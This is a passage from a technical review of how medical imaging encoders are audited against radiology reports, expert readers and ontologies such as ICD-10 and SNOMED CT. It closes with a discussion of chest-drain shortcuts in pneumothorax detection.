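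They also showed that an encoder can be made to match a wrong hierarchy. In one test, they swapped two classes in the tree, such as automobile and frog, and trained a small network to rearrange the vectors to fit. The vectors moved closer to the wrong tree, but accuracy fell. In a large CLIP model, it dropped from about 95 to 73 percent when text descriptions represented the classes. A good match after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has learned medicine, since training could also have produced a match with a nonsensical tree.

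The first step of this method would have to change for chest X-rays. The average vectors for effusion and atelectasis would come from many of the same images, so the two could be neighbours in the tree even if the encoder can tell them apart. For findings with boxes in PadChest-GR, an auditor could avoid this by cropping out each finding and building the tree from the crops.

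## Do the named concepts agree with radiology reports and expert readers?

A taxonomy describes how findings relate to each other, so it can't show whether a particular patient has one. If a feature named "ascites" (free fluid in the abdomen) is active on a CT scan, an auditor needs evidence from outside the encoder to check whether the patient has ascites. The scan's radiology report is the cheapest source, because a language model can check the features' names against thousands of reports. Having radiologists read the images is slower and more expensive, but they can see findings that the report doesn't mention.

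### A language model as judge

Haque and colleagues, who named the features of an abdominal CT encoder after the closest medical terms, used MedGemma as the judge. For each scan, they collected the names of all features with an activation above a threshold. MedGemma received each name together with the patient's report and divided a probability of 1 among three verdicts. Aligned means that the report supports the concept, Unaligned that it contradicts the concept or offers no support for it, and Uncertain that the text is too vague to decide. Only the most probable verdict for each concept counts. If $n_c$ of a scan's $n$ active concepts receive verdict $c$, the score for that verdict is its share:

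$$S_c = \frac{n_c}{n}$$

If MedGemma labeled 8 of 25 concepts Aligned, 15 Unaligned and 2 Uncertain, the scores would be 0.32, 0.60 and 0.08. A label with a probability of 0.40 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.99.

The real results for MerlinPlus, a collection of 25,494 scans, were similar to this invented example. For the 25 most active concepts per scan, the median Aligned score was about 0.30 to 0.35, and Uncertain scores were typically below 0.1. On AbdomenAtlas 3.0, which has 9,262 scans from 17 public datasets, the median Aligned score was below 0.1 and the median Unaligned score was above 0.8. Haque and colleagues think differences in the detail and style of the reports probably explain the gap. They trained a separate autoencoder for each collection, so one set of features may also be worse than the other.

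Even the better figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Nearly every abdominal CT report mentions the liver and kidneys, so a feature with a general anatomical name would often count as Aligned whoever the patient was. An auditor could test this by scoring each patient's concepts against another patient's report. If the Aligned score were still 0.25, most of the 0.30 to 0.35 would not depend on the individual patient. Haque and colleagues report no such comparison. They found that alignment fell when they included the 35 most active concepts instead of the top 25, which suggests that more active concepts have better-supported names. But features with general names may also activate most strongly, which could explain the same drop.

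The scores also do not account for findings that the features miss. If the report describes a kidney tumour and none of the 25 concepts mentions one, the omission does not affect the Aligned score.

### Repeatable verdicts

Haque and colleagues repeated the scoring at several decoding temperatures between 0.0 and 0.5 and got nearly the same distributions each time. The decoding temperature $T$ controls how much randomness enters a language model's choice of words. If the model gives option $c$ the raw score $\ell_c$, the option's probability is

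$$p_c(T) = \frac{e^{\ell_c / T}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'} / T}}$$

Suppose the three verdicts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, they become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The order stays the same at every temperature above zero, so the verdict cannot change if the method picks the largest probability directly. If MedGemma instead writes its answer as text, some verdicts could change, but few are likely to at low temperatures.

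The experiment therefore shows that the judge gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The experiment would give the same result even if MedGemma consistently misread "no evidence of ascites" as support for ascites. To test correctness, clinicians would need to judge a sample of the same concept-report pairs. Haque and colleagues leave this to future work. Rewording the question or using a different language model would also be a harder test than changing the temperature.

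### Findings that reports leave out

Radiologists write reports to answer a clinical question, and they often omit normal structures and minor findings. A feature could correctly detect a small cyst that the radiologist saw but didn't think worth mentioning, and MedGemma would label it Unaligned. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that an Unaligned verdict indicates missing support in the text, not a definite clinical error, and that the reports therefore limit how high the scores can go.

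The reply is correct, but it weakens the score as a test. An Unaligned score of 0.8 could come from an encoder that detects more than the reports describe or from features with mostly wrong names. A radiologist could tell these cases apart by checking a random sample of Unaligned concepts against the scans. In the invented example, confirming 6 of the 15 would raise the number of correct concepts from 8 to 14 out of 25.

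How much a missing mention matters depends on the finding. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the text of 203,602 chest X-ray reports from a Munich hospital into 19 concepts. In the training set, 94 percent of images had a report that commented on pleural effusion, and about a quarter of those labels were positive. Only 7 percent had a report that commented on emphysema (permanently damaged, overinflated lung tissue), and 99 percent of those labels were positive. Radiologists there evidently comment on effusion whether or not they see it, but mention emphysema almost only when they see it. So if a model predicts an effusion that the report doesn't mention, the omission is unusual. Reports normally leave out emphysema when the lungs are healthy, and might also do so when the case is mild.

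Drexel and colleagues mostly left a concept unlabelled if the report did not mention it. But for some findings, they assumed that an unmentioned finding was absent if the report covered more than 65 percent of the other pathologies. Their percentages imply that the test set had about 760 negative labels for fibrosis (scarring of the lung), and that all but about 37 came from this assumption rather than from an explicit statement in a report. The AUROC of 0.794 for fibrosis therefore mainly measures how well the model separates X-rays with reported fibrosis from X-rays whose reports don't mention it.

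### Radiologists rate labels, maps and text

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, RadPRISM has its concepts fixed before training. Two radiologists defined the 19 concepts, and the model computes a separate image vector $\mathbf{v}^{(k)}$ for each. Training aligns this vector only with the part of the report about concept $k$, and the total loss is the average of 19 contrastive losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}^{(k)}, \qquad K = 19$$

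On the hospital's own test images, the model's average AUROC without training on labelled examples was 0.868, compared with 0.717 for a model that aligned one image vector with the whole report. The concept names are therefore part of the model's design, but we still need to check whether it applies them correctly to a particular patient.

Six radiology residents, supervised by two board-certified radiologists, rated the model's outputs on 200 chest X-rays, 100 from Munich and 100 from a part of CheXpert. For each concept, they rated three outputs separately: the label (present or absent), a map of the image regions the model weighted most, and a description retrieved from the training reports. Across all concepts, they rated 83 percent of labels and 85 percent of maps correct. They rated the first retrieved description correct in about two thirds of cases, and at least one of the first three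 correct in 78 percent.

The averages hide large differences between concepts. The table shows the percentage of outputs that readers rated fully correct on the CheXpert images.

| Concept | Label | Map | First retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 98 | 76 | 89 |
| Central venous access | 97 | 91 | 83 |
| Pleural effusion | 90 | 91 | 68 |
| Pneumothorax | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| Feeding tube | 77 | 73 | 64 |
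| Fracture | 59 | 70 | 64 |
| Pulmonary edema | 55 | 76 | 56 |

With about 100 images per concept, the standard error for the feeding-tube labels is about 4 percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the gap between 77 and 98 percent. But 77 percent is less impressive if few of the patients have a feeding tube. Fewer than 1 percent of images in the Munich archive show one, though the sampling plan guaranteed at least four among the 100 Munich images. Readers rated 73 percent of the labels on those 100 images correct, and a model that always answered "no feeding tube" might well have done better. Auditors should report results separately for images with and without the finding.

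The model did well on pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue) when tested against radiology reports, but much less well when expert readers checked its labels. Against labels from the Munich reports, it had an AUROC of 0.936, its best for any disease. Yet readers rated only 72 percent of its edema labels correct on Munich images and 55 percent on CheXpert images, where guessing would score about 50. One likely reason is that most reports don't mention edema, so only about 1.3 percent of the Munich test images had a label for it. The AUROC covers only this small group, whereas the readers rated a much wider range of patients. The threshold for calling edema present also came from the labelled images and may not suit the rest.

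A model can also assign the correct label using the wrong part of the image. For pneumothorax, the AUROC on the CheXpert test images was 0.973, but the point with the most weight fell inside the area radiologists had marked in only 10 percent of cases, with a confidence interval from 0 to 30 percent. Drexel and colleagues suspect that the line of the collapsed lung is too thin for the model's image resolution and that the model relied on context, such as a chest tube. But the residents rated 55 percent of the pneumothorax maps correct. They also rated maps for X-rays without a pneumothorax, which could presumably count as correct if they highlighted where one would appear.

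The retrieved descriptions are more specific than the labels, so they can be wrong in more ways. For one patient with a suspected early infiltrate on the right, the model retrieved a sentence about infiltrates in the right lower lobe that "remain clearly visible". The sentence gives the correct side, but it is more certain than the original report, and "remain" implies a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the model never received. If the readers had rated only the labels, they would have missed such errors.

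The readers saw the model's answers while they looked at the image, which probably made their ratings more favourable, because it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to arrive at a different one. Each case also had only one reader, so we don't know how often a second resident would have agreed. Having two readers label each image before seeing any output would address both problems.

### Observations mined from CT reports

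Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, extended CLEAR's approach from chest X-rays to three-dimensional CT scans. They used a language model to list the descriptive observations in about 48,000 findings sections from chest and abdominal CT reports. Removing exact duplicates left 376,194 phrases, including negated ones and many that differ only slightly in wording. As in CLEAR, the similarity between a scan and each phrase determines how much the phrase contributes to the scan's new vector.

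Wu and colleagues tested the encoder on scans from three collections, whose labels depend on radiology reports to different degrees. On held-out scans from CT-RATE, which also supplied much of the training data, the encoder had an average AUROC of 0.749 for 18 findings. On scans from the Penn Medicine BioBank, it scored 0.689 for the chest and 0.683 for the abdomen. Both sets of labels come from reports. Software extracted the CT-RATE labels, while Wu and colleagues used phrase rules to derive the Penn labels and tuned the chest rules to agree with the CT-RATE labels. They list this shared origin among the study's limitations. On scans of abdominal injuries from the third collection, which has its own reference labels, the AUROC was 0.675.

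They also compared the phrases with RadLex. Phrases further apart in its hierarchy tended to have vectors further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.565. This comparison used no images and covered only the 5.4 percent of phrases that they could match to RadLex. It shows that the language model behind the vectors organises radiological terms sensibly, but an encoder that assigned these phrases to the wrong patients would get the same result.

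The most independent check used 313 scans on which trained annotators had outlined findings in three dimensions, with a radiologist reviewing their work. The reports determined which findings the annotators outlined, but the volumes came from the images. If a score reflects the finding itself, it should tend to be higher when more of the lung is affected. The correlation between score and outlined volume was 0.58 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), 0.52 for thickening of the septa (the thin walls between sections of the lung), and only 0.17 for lung nodules.

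### A true observation can be the wrong evidence

Wu and colleagues then asked which observations a classifier relies on when it predicts a diagnosis. They trained linear probes for 221 groups of diagnosis codes recorded during the same hospital visit as a CT scan of the lung arteries. For each diagnosis $q$ and observation $j$, they calculated

$$a_{qj} = \mathbf{w}_q^\top \tilde{\mathbf{e}}_j$$

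where $\mathbf{w}_q$ contains the probe's weights and $\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_j$ is the direction of the observation's text vector after subtracting the average of all observations. A high value means that the probe points in the direction of that observation.

For bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways) and pneumonia, the leading observations described the disease. But one phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Many of these patients may have had calcified arteries, and radiologists may have noted them in the reports. MedGemma and a radiologist would then both confirm the observation, although it is not specific evidence for any of those three diagnoses. Wu and colleagues suggest that the deposits reflect age and cardiovascular disease, which would still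 make them useful for prediction.

They point out that $a_{qj}$ describes the probe in general, not how it uses an observation for a particular patient, which also depends on how similar that patient's scan is to the phrase. No radiologist independently checked their classification of observations as relevant or irrelevant to a diagnosis.

For 86 diagnoses, they rebuilt the scan's vector using only observations that clinician-defined rules linked to the diagnosis, and retrained the probes. The average AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 for the full set. For most diagnoses, this is weak evidence that the probe now relies on different information in the scan, because the median restricted set still had 1,744 observations. That is more than the 768 numbers in the image vector, so much of the original information could remain, as with CLEAR's filtered observations. The result for hypovolemia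 (too little circulating blood) is more informative because its set had only 56 observations, which limits the new vector to 56 independent numbers. The AUROC still rose from 0.708 to 0.730.

### When every check goes back to the same report

A language-model judge can determine whether a text supports a phrase for far more patients than a person could. The report records what a radiologist considered worth writing down, knowing why the patient was being examined. A radiologist who looks at the image again can confirm a finding the report omitted or reject one it got wrong, but only if the finding is visible. Drexel and colleagues note that rib fractures are hard for people to see even at full resolution.

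Radiologists can also check how well a language model labels reports, which is a different task from checking an image. In a separate part of the RadPRISM study, three residents corrected the language model's labels for 200 reports. The original labels agreed well with the corrected ones, with a median F1 of 0.89 across concepts, but the residents started from the model's labels, which probably increased the agreement. For pulmonary edema, the residents often disagreed about what the reports said, with a reliability score of 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Only 13 of the 200 reports mentioned edema, so a few cases had a large effect on this score. Still, when doctors read the same sentence differently, the model's labels cannot match all of their readings.

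Agreement between these sources is weaker evidence if they share an origin. MerlinPlus has 25,494 scans, exactly as many as the original Merlin collection described by Wu and colleagues, where 15,314 scans form the training set. The Merlin encoder therefore probably learned from many of the scans and reports that MedGemma later used to judge its features. This could help explain why alignment was so much higher on MerlinPlus than on AbdomenAtlas. Scoring only the scans outside Merlin's training set would show how much of the advantage remains.

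Outlines drawn on the images may not solve the problem. According to *Merlin Plus* (2026), the paper that describes the dataset, a segmentation model first learned to outline tumours from reports, without any example outlines. Software then adjusted its outlines to fit the number, size and location of the tumours in each report, and four radiologists revised the outlines that matched the reports worst. If a report missed a tumour, the outline could be missing too, and MedGemma would label a feature Unaligned even though it had correctly detected the tumour. The report, the outline and the label would agree, but all three would depend on one radiologist's reading of the scan.

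## Is a medical ontology a sound standard for a representation?

If an encoder's representation doesn't match an ontology, the encoder may have learned medicine badly. But the ontology may also separate diseases by something no image shows, or the people who assigned the labels may not have followed it. A low score doesn't distinguish between these three cases, so an auditor has to know how the ontology groups diseases before attributing the score to the encoder.

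### What the branches stand for

The World Health Organization describes ICD-10 in its manual as a "variable-axis classification", meaning that the principle of division changes from one part of the tree to another. Some chapters cover a body system, such as the respiratory system. Others collect infections, injuries or conditions of the newborn, wherever in the body they occur. The chapter on infections groups diseases by how they spread and what kind of organism causes them. The chapter on tumours separates them first by behaviour, such as benign or malignant, and then mostly by site. In the chapter on external causes, an extra character can record what the patient was doing at the time.

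This structure developed from a scheme by William Farr, a nineteenth-century British statistician. WHO calls it "in some ways arbitrary" but more useful for epidemiology than any alternative tested. WHO has also adjusted the classification for other purposes, such as social security statistics. When a condition could go in two places, chapters such as those on infections and injuries usually take priority over those on body systems. Farr wrote in 1856 that the physician, the pathologist and the jurist could each legitimately classify diseases in their own way, a passage that a later edition of WHO's manual quotes.

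NHS's *Other diseases of pleura*, a page of the British health service's ICD-10 browser, puts pneumothorax (J93) in the same block as pleural effusion (J90) because both affect the pleura, the lining of the lungs and chest wall. But J93 excludes pneumothorax caused by an injury (S27.0), present around birth (P25.1) or due to tuberculosis (A15–A16), each of which belongs to a different chapter.

Suppose the correct code is J93.1, "other spontaneous pneumothorax". The table shows the scores three wrong answers would get on the Hierarchical Overlap Score (HOS), which gives credit for shared ancestors, again excluding the root.

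| Predicted code | Steps from J93.1 | HOS | What the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| J93.9 Pneumothorax, unspecified | 2 | 0.75 | Left out the type |
| J90 Pleural effusion | 3 | 0.57 | Reported fluid instead of air |
| S27.0 Traumatic pneumothorax | 8 | 0 | Gave the wrong cause |

A radiologist would probably consider the second answer worse than the third, because the model has mistaken air for fluid. ICD-10 ranks them the other way round, and the third answer would also count as a catastrophic error because it is in another main branch. ICD-10's arrangement makes sense for counting injuries, but it is misleading as a scale for mistakes in reading X-rays.

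### Why one tree is not enough

A different tree could put all kinds of pneumothorax together, but it would then have to separate conditions with the same cause. Take four conditions: an effusion due to tuberculosis ($a$), an effusion due to injury ($b$), a pneumothorax due to tuberculosis ($c$) and a pneumothorax due to injury ($d$). An encoder with one direction for appearance and another for cause could place them at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Conditions that share either property are then 1 apart, and conditions that share neither are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The four points form three different sets of two pairs, with these total distances:

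$$d(a,b) + d(c,d) = 2$$

$$d(a,c) + d(b,d) = 2$$

$$d(a,d) + d(b,c) = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$$

In any tree, the two largest of these sums must be equal, whatever the branch lengths. Here they are 2.83 and 2, so no tree can reproduce the square. Even if an encoder had learned both relations perfectly, no tree could match all of its distances.

SNOMED CT avoids this choice because it can place a traumatic pneumothorax under both pneumothorax and chest injury. But a short path between two concepts then no longer shows which property they share. To find out, an auditor has to follow one kind of relation at a time, such as only the links to body sites or only those to causes.

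Editions of the same standard can differ too. In *ICD-10-GM Version 2025*, the German version of ICD-10 published by the federal institute BfArM, J93 also excludes pneumothorax caused by medical treatment, which has the code J95.80. The NHS page does not list this exclusion. Two auditors who both cite ICD-10 could therefore get different distances for the same pair of conditions, so they should state the edition.

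### Sharks, whales and what an image can show

The same problem arises outside medicine with the photograph for which an image classifier split its prediction among shark, whale and dolphin. Boggust and colleagues point out that the features that separate fish from aquatic mammals, such as gills and blowholes, are unlikely to be visible in 32-by-32-pixel images. A model trained only on such images could reasonably learn to group sharks with whales, which would be an error under the hierarchy.

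They suggest two remedies, depending on what the model is for. If it has to represent biology, developers can train it on images that show the relevant features, or add other information about the animal. If only appearance matters, developers can score it against a hierarchy based on visual similarity. For pneumothorax, the first remedy might mean giving the model the patient's history, and the second would put spontaneous and traumatic cases under one parent category.

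The second remedy is open to abuse, because an auditor who redraws the hierarchy after seeing the errors can make almost any model look well organised. To prevent this, radiologists could draw up the visual hierarchy before anyone runs the encoder.

Some divisions have no basis in either biology or appearance. The CIFAR-100 hierarchy used for these photographs requires five classes per group, so it splits vehicles into two groups. Boggust and colleagues found that moving up to the second vehicle group did not resolve the model's uncertainty, a result that reflects the hierarchy more than the model. ICD-10 has a similar but milder constraint. The fourth character of a code is a single digit, so a category can have at most ten subcategories, even if doctors would like to distinguish more.

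### What four coding experts found in MIMIC-III

Boggust and colleagues also used their method to examine labels instead of a model. The labels were codes from ICD-9, the previous revision, that hospital coders had assigned to the clinical notes in MIMIC-III. Four experts compared these labels with the ICD-9 hierarchy, which has 21,116 nodes on seven levels. Two were professional coders with decades of experience at major hospitals, and two oversaw the use of ICD at national health organisations.

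The data came from 3,372 notes. For each note, the software counted the codes at every node or anywhere below it, so the experts could start with broad groups and work down without reading thousands of records. They explored the results in an interactive display and said aloud what matched or contradicted their experience.

Some patterns were expected. One coder said that a single hospital visit could well have twenty diagnosis codes and two procedure codes. Diabetes and other metabolic diseases often occurred with high blood pressure, as they do in patients.

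The experts were worried that the labels were mostly for common diseases of the heart, circulation and metabolism, with very few for pregnancy and childbirth. That mix is plausible for a large hospital, but a model trained on these notes might do badly in a maternity clinic. The experts were also worried by the frequent use of "other" and "unspecified" codes, such as "other and unspecified anemias". The coders explained that good practice often means asking the doctor for enough detail to assign a specific code. A model trained on these labels could learn to choose vague codes when the notes support a precise one, or fail to learn the differences between the diseases those codes cover.

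WHO partly addressed the problem of vague codes by making codes more specific in the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10. It is unclear how far ICD-9 caused that problem, because the coders' explanation suggests that some vague codes came from colleagues who didn't ask the doctor. The shortage of pregnancy codes reflects which patients the hospital treated, so no revision of ICD could correct it.

ICD-10 also still contains vague codes. According to WHO's manual, a statistical classification needs them because it has a limited number of categories and must have a place for every condition. A final .8 generally means "other", and a final .9 mostly repeats the meaning of the parent category. J93.9, "pneumothorax, unspecified", therefore means much the same as J93, "pneumothorax", but sits one level lower in the tree. If the correct answer is J93.1, predicting J93 gives an HOS of 0.86, while predicting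 J93.9 gives 0.75, despite their similar meaning. Kendall's tau, which measures whether specific terms are farther from the centre than general ones, also rewards an encoder for placing J93.9 farther out than J93. An auditor can remove this problem by merging the .9 codes with their parents before scoring. The .8 codes are harder to handle because the conditions they group may have little in common except that they lack their own codes.

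The evidence from the four experts is limited, because Boggust and colleagues describe their interviews as exploratory and did not compare the method with other ways of auditing a dataset. But the experts found problems that scoring a model on its agreement with these labels would have hidden, because a model that copied the coders' habit of vague labeling would have scored well.

### Codes that record more than the disease

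Doctors and coders may also choose a code for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) gives an example from German general practice. A patient has borderline high blood pressure that does not yet need medication. The doctor enters I10, essential hypertension, because it is the closest code available and justifies the follow-up visit for billing. Entering no code, or only a symptom, would lead to questions from the association that handles doctors' payments. In the database, this patient looks the same as one with definite hypertension.

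Data quality checks would not detect this, because the code is valid and follows the rules. Suppose 1,000 patients have the hypertension code I10, and 200 of them are borderline cases. A model that identified exactly the other 800 would appear to miss 20 percent of patients with hypertension, while a model that had learned the billing habit could score perfectly.

Stummer proposes scoring each code from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to reflect the patient's actual condition. The score would depend on how common the diagnosis is among similar patients, which other codes the patient has, and how the institution has coded in the past. This could help find routine overcoding, but the score might also be too low for correct diagnoses that are unusual for the patient's age or sex. Stummer acknowledges that the score could give a false sense of precision.

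The argument is plausible, but the work contains no empirical test, and its examples come mainly from outpatient care in Germany. Stummer suggests that such coding may substantially inflate the recorded prevalence of hypertension, but does not measure by how much. The CT probes that Wu and colleagues trained on diagnosis codes from hospital visits are exposed to this problem. The PadChest-GR labels are much less exposed, because they describe what radiologists saw in the image and were not used for billing.

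### Models and records with a different order

Models trained on medical records offer some evidence about what a representation looks like when it isn't made to follow ICD. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of electronic health records (EHR) from the same Boston hospital. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's internal vectors and used a language model to interpret the features. They concluded that the model had learned an ontology distinct from ICD, with features organised by how common things are.

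This does not mean that the model contradicts ICD, because its features also aligned with groups of ICD diagnoses that the researchers had held out for testing. Some individual features appeared to match clinical syndromes, which are sets of signs and symptoms that tend to occur together. A syndrome can involve several organs, so its parts may be in different ICD chapters. For instance, a feature for heart failure might respond to both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. ICD-10 puts the enlarged heart under circulatory diseases and the fluid under respiratory ones, so a tree-based score could penalise the model for a connection that doctors consider important.

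The order by prevalence is harder to interpret because it may come from the model, the autoencoder, or both. Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct records well on average, so common conditions may get their own features while rare ones share features. Repeating the analysis on a sample with equal numbers of common and rare conditions would help separate these explanations.

In clinical notes, too, concepts that occur together are not necessarily close in meaning. Noori, Mohanty and Manda (2025), in *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV*, measured how often two SNOMED CT concepts appear in the same note, compared with what chance would produce:

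$$\text{NPMI}(x, y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares of notes that mention each concept, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that mention both. If each concept appears in 10 percent of notes and they occur independently, 1 percent of notes mention both and the score is 0. If 5 percent mention both instead, the score is 0.54. The maximum is 1.

They compared these scores with the cosine similarity between the concepts' vectors from language models trained on biomedical or clinical text, and found only a weak relationship. Many pairs with similar vectors rarely appeared in the same note. Some of these pairs reflected known links in diagnosis or treatment that the SNOMED CT hierarchy does not contain.

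Noori and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. The relationship may look weak partly because nearly all the vector similarities were between 0.7 and 0.9, a range so narrow that even a real relationship would be hard to see. The result still illustrates that "often occurs with", "is similar in meaning to" and "is a kind of" are different relations, and that a representation can follow one of them closely and score badly on another.

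Neither study used images. One model learned from sequences of events in patients' records and the others from text, so the results do not show how a chest X-ray encoder arranges its concepts. They only make it less surprising that a model trained on clinical data would depart from an official hierarchy.

### Why use a shared standard at all?

Boggust and colleagues argue that without an explicit hierarchy, the analyst has to judge a model's concepts against their own mental picture. Only specialists can do this, and nobody else can check the comparison. A published hierarchy may not match any individual doctor's thinking, but everyone can see what it contains. For example, ICD-10 treats pneumothorax oddly, but anyone can read the exclusions and correct for them, which they couldn't do if a radiologist simply felt that an encoder's groups were wrong.

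The study by Noori and colleagues shows how easily people can be too generous when they judge clusters by intuition. They sorted the concept vectors into eight clusters and judged that these aligned with established clinical categories. But pleural effusion was in the cluster they called "Anatomical Structures and Normal Findings", with "right lung structure" and "normal head", and cardiomegaly was in a cluster with "warm skin" and "patient's condition stable". Comparing the clusters with SNOMED CT would have revealed both mismatches, and in these cases the fault would lie in the vectors or the clustering, not in SNOMED CT.

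Boggust and colleagues also acknowledge that a formal hierarchy favours knowledge that is easy to write down and leaves out the ways of grouping diseases that doctors develop through training and experience. It treats membership as all or nothing, whereas people regard some members of a category as more typical than others. These limitations are good reasons to use several hierarchies and to let clinicians object to them, but they do not make an unwritten standard more reliable.

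### Reading a low score

An auditor can narrow down the cause of a low score by comparing the same encoder with several hierarchies, such as one based on appearance and one based on cause. Suppose an encoder scores about 0.1 against shuffled trees, 0.2 against the tree of causes and 0.6 against the tree of appearances. The encoder has organised the findings mostly by how they look. If it scored 0.1 against both unshuffled trees, the case against the encoder would be much stronger, though noisy labels could still contribute to the low scores.

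Averages can hide the source of the problem, so it also helps to list the pairs of concepts that lower the score most. If most are pairs like spontaneous and traumatic pneumothorax, the standard requires information that the image may not contain. Pairs like fracture and nodule differ in appearance as well as in the tree, so if they fill the list, the encoder or its labels need attention. A radiologist can check a few dozen pairs in an afternoon.

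The choice of hierarchy matters even when encoders are only compared with each other, because faults in the tree affect some encoders more than others. An encoder that groups findings by appearance loses more on ICD-10 than one that has learned cues about causes from the wording of reports, even if the first interprets images better.

A low score can also matter when the encoder has no defect. A hospital that wants to search its archive for similar-looking images can ignore a poor match with an ontology organized by cause. But if it wants software that suggests why a patient has a pneumothorax, the poor match is a warning that the image vector may not contain the answer and that the software will also need the patient's history.

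## Can a representation match the ontology and still mix distinct mechanisms?

An encoder that scores well against a hierarchy that radiologists accept does not necessarily separate the mechanisms behind the findings.

Alignment scores rise when related concepts lie close together, when general and specific terms come in the right order, or when wrong answers are close to the correct ones. But related concepts, and even two cases of the same concept, can have different causes in the patient or rest on different evidence in the image. An encoder can therefore earn a high score without distinguishing those causes or kinds of evidence. The score can't rule out mixed mechanisms, though this argument doesn't show that well-aligned encoders do mix them.

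The silhouette, a common measure of clustering, is an extreme case. If a vector's average distance is $a$ from the other members of its group and $b$ from the nearest other group, its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The maximum silhouette of 1 requires $a = 0$, so all the vectors in a group must be identical. An encoder that gave every skeletal finding one vector and every lung finding another would have a perfect silhouette against the main branches of a taxonomy, but it couldn't distinguish a fracture from osteopenia. Kendall's tau and the Hierarchical Overlap Score would both penalise that encoder, but neither accounts for what caused a finding or which part of the image the encoder relied on.

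### A drain detector named "pneumothorax"

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 show a pneumothorax. Of those 100 patients, 80 already have a chest drain. Another 20 patients have no pneumothorax but have a drain for some other reason, such as an effusion. One feature of the encoder responds only to drains.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain (feature active) | 80 | 20 |
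| No drain (feature inactive) | 20 | 880 |

As a detector of pneumothorax, this feature has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 97.8 percent (880 of 900). Its correlation with the pneumothorax label is

$$\phi = \frac{80 \cdot 880 - 20 \cdot 20}{\sqrt{100 \cdot 900 \cdot 100 \cdot 900}} \approx 0.78$$

Yet it misses every pneumothorax without a drain.

A second feature might respond to the edge of the collapsed lung, miss 20 small pneumothoraces and give 20 false alarms. It would have the same sensitivity, specificity and correlation as the first. An auditor would probably name both features "pneumothorax" and put them at the same node of the taxonomy. The auditor could tell them apart only by sorting the X-rays by whether they show a drain.

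The drain detector fails on patients without a drain, who most need a diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) points out that patients with a drain are already being treated and are at much less risk from the pneumothorax.

The 80 percent in this example is realistic. In the test set of *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), 156 of the 195 X-rays with a pneumothorax (80 percent) also showed a chest tube. But the system in that study, which could also identify chest tubes, classified pneumothorax about equally well with and without them, so a model doesn't have to rely on this shortcut even when the data makes it available.

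### What the drain studies tested

The clearest evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers, and the best-known result is for a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH ChestX-ray14. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) cites the network's AUROC for pneumothorax as 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

The drain may not be the only reason for this gap, since doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. But size cannot explain why the classifiers in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gave a higher probability of pneumothorax to X-rays with a drain even when the patient had no pneumothorax. Another result from that study fits a drain shortcut less well. Such a shortcut should cause false alarms where drains are common, but among X-rays without a pneumothorax, the groups on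 which the models did worst had fewer drains than average.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six vision-language encoders: MedCLIP, BioViL, BioViL-T, MedImageInsight, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP. They used text prompts, so no newly trained classifier could introduce the shortcut. Their main measure starts from AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, and adjusts it for how common the finding is:

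$$\text{AUPRC}_{adj} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{AUPRC})}{\log(\text{share of positive images})}$$

On the rescaled AUPRC, random guessing gets about 0 and perfect ranking gets 1. If 10 percent of the images were positive, an AUPRC of 0.5 would become 0.70. Five encoders scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on images with drains than on images without them. CXR-CLIP had no such gap, although the abstract says that all the models did worse without drains. It detected pneumothorax no better than chance on MIMIC-CXR, so the lack of a gap doesn't suggest robustness.

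How much an auditor can learn from such a gap depends on which X-rays without a pneumothorax they use for comparison. If they compare both kinds of pneumothorax with the same 900 other X-rays, the invented drain detector has an AUROC of 0.99 for patients with drains and 0.49 for patients without. If they instead compare X-rays with drains only with each other, and do the same for X-rays without drains, the AUROC is 0.50 in both groups, so the gap disappears even though the feature still detects only drains.

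Sourget and colleagues also generated drain labels for X-rays without a pneumothorax, which suggests that they compared X-rays with and without a pneumothorax separately for patients with drains and patients without them. In that case, a feature that detected only drains could not have produced the gap they found. Larger pneumothoraces in the patients with drains might explain part of it.

Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 linear probes at successive depths of MedCLIP's image encoder and trained them on NIH ChestX-ray14. The last probe had an AUROC of 0.839 for pneumothorax overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Their subgroup counts suggest that they, too, compared positive and negative images with the same drain status, so this small gap is little evidence for or against the shortcut.

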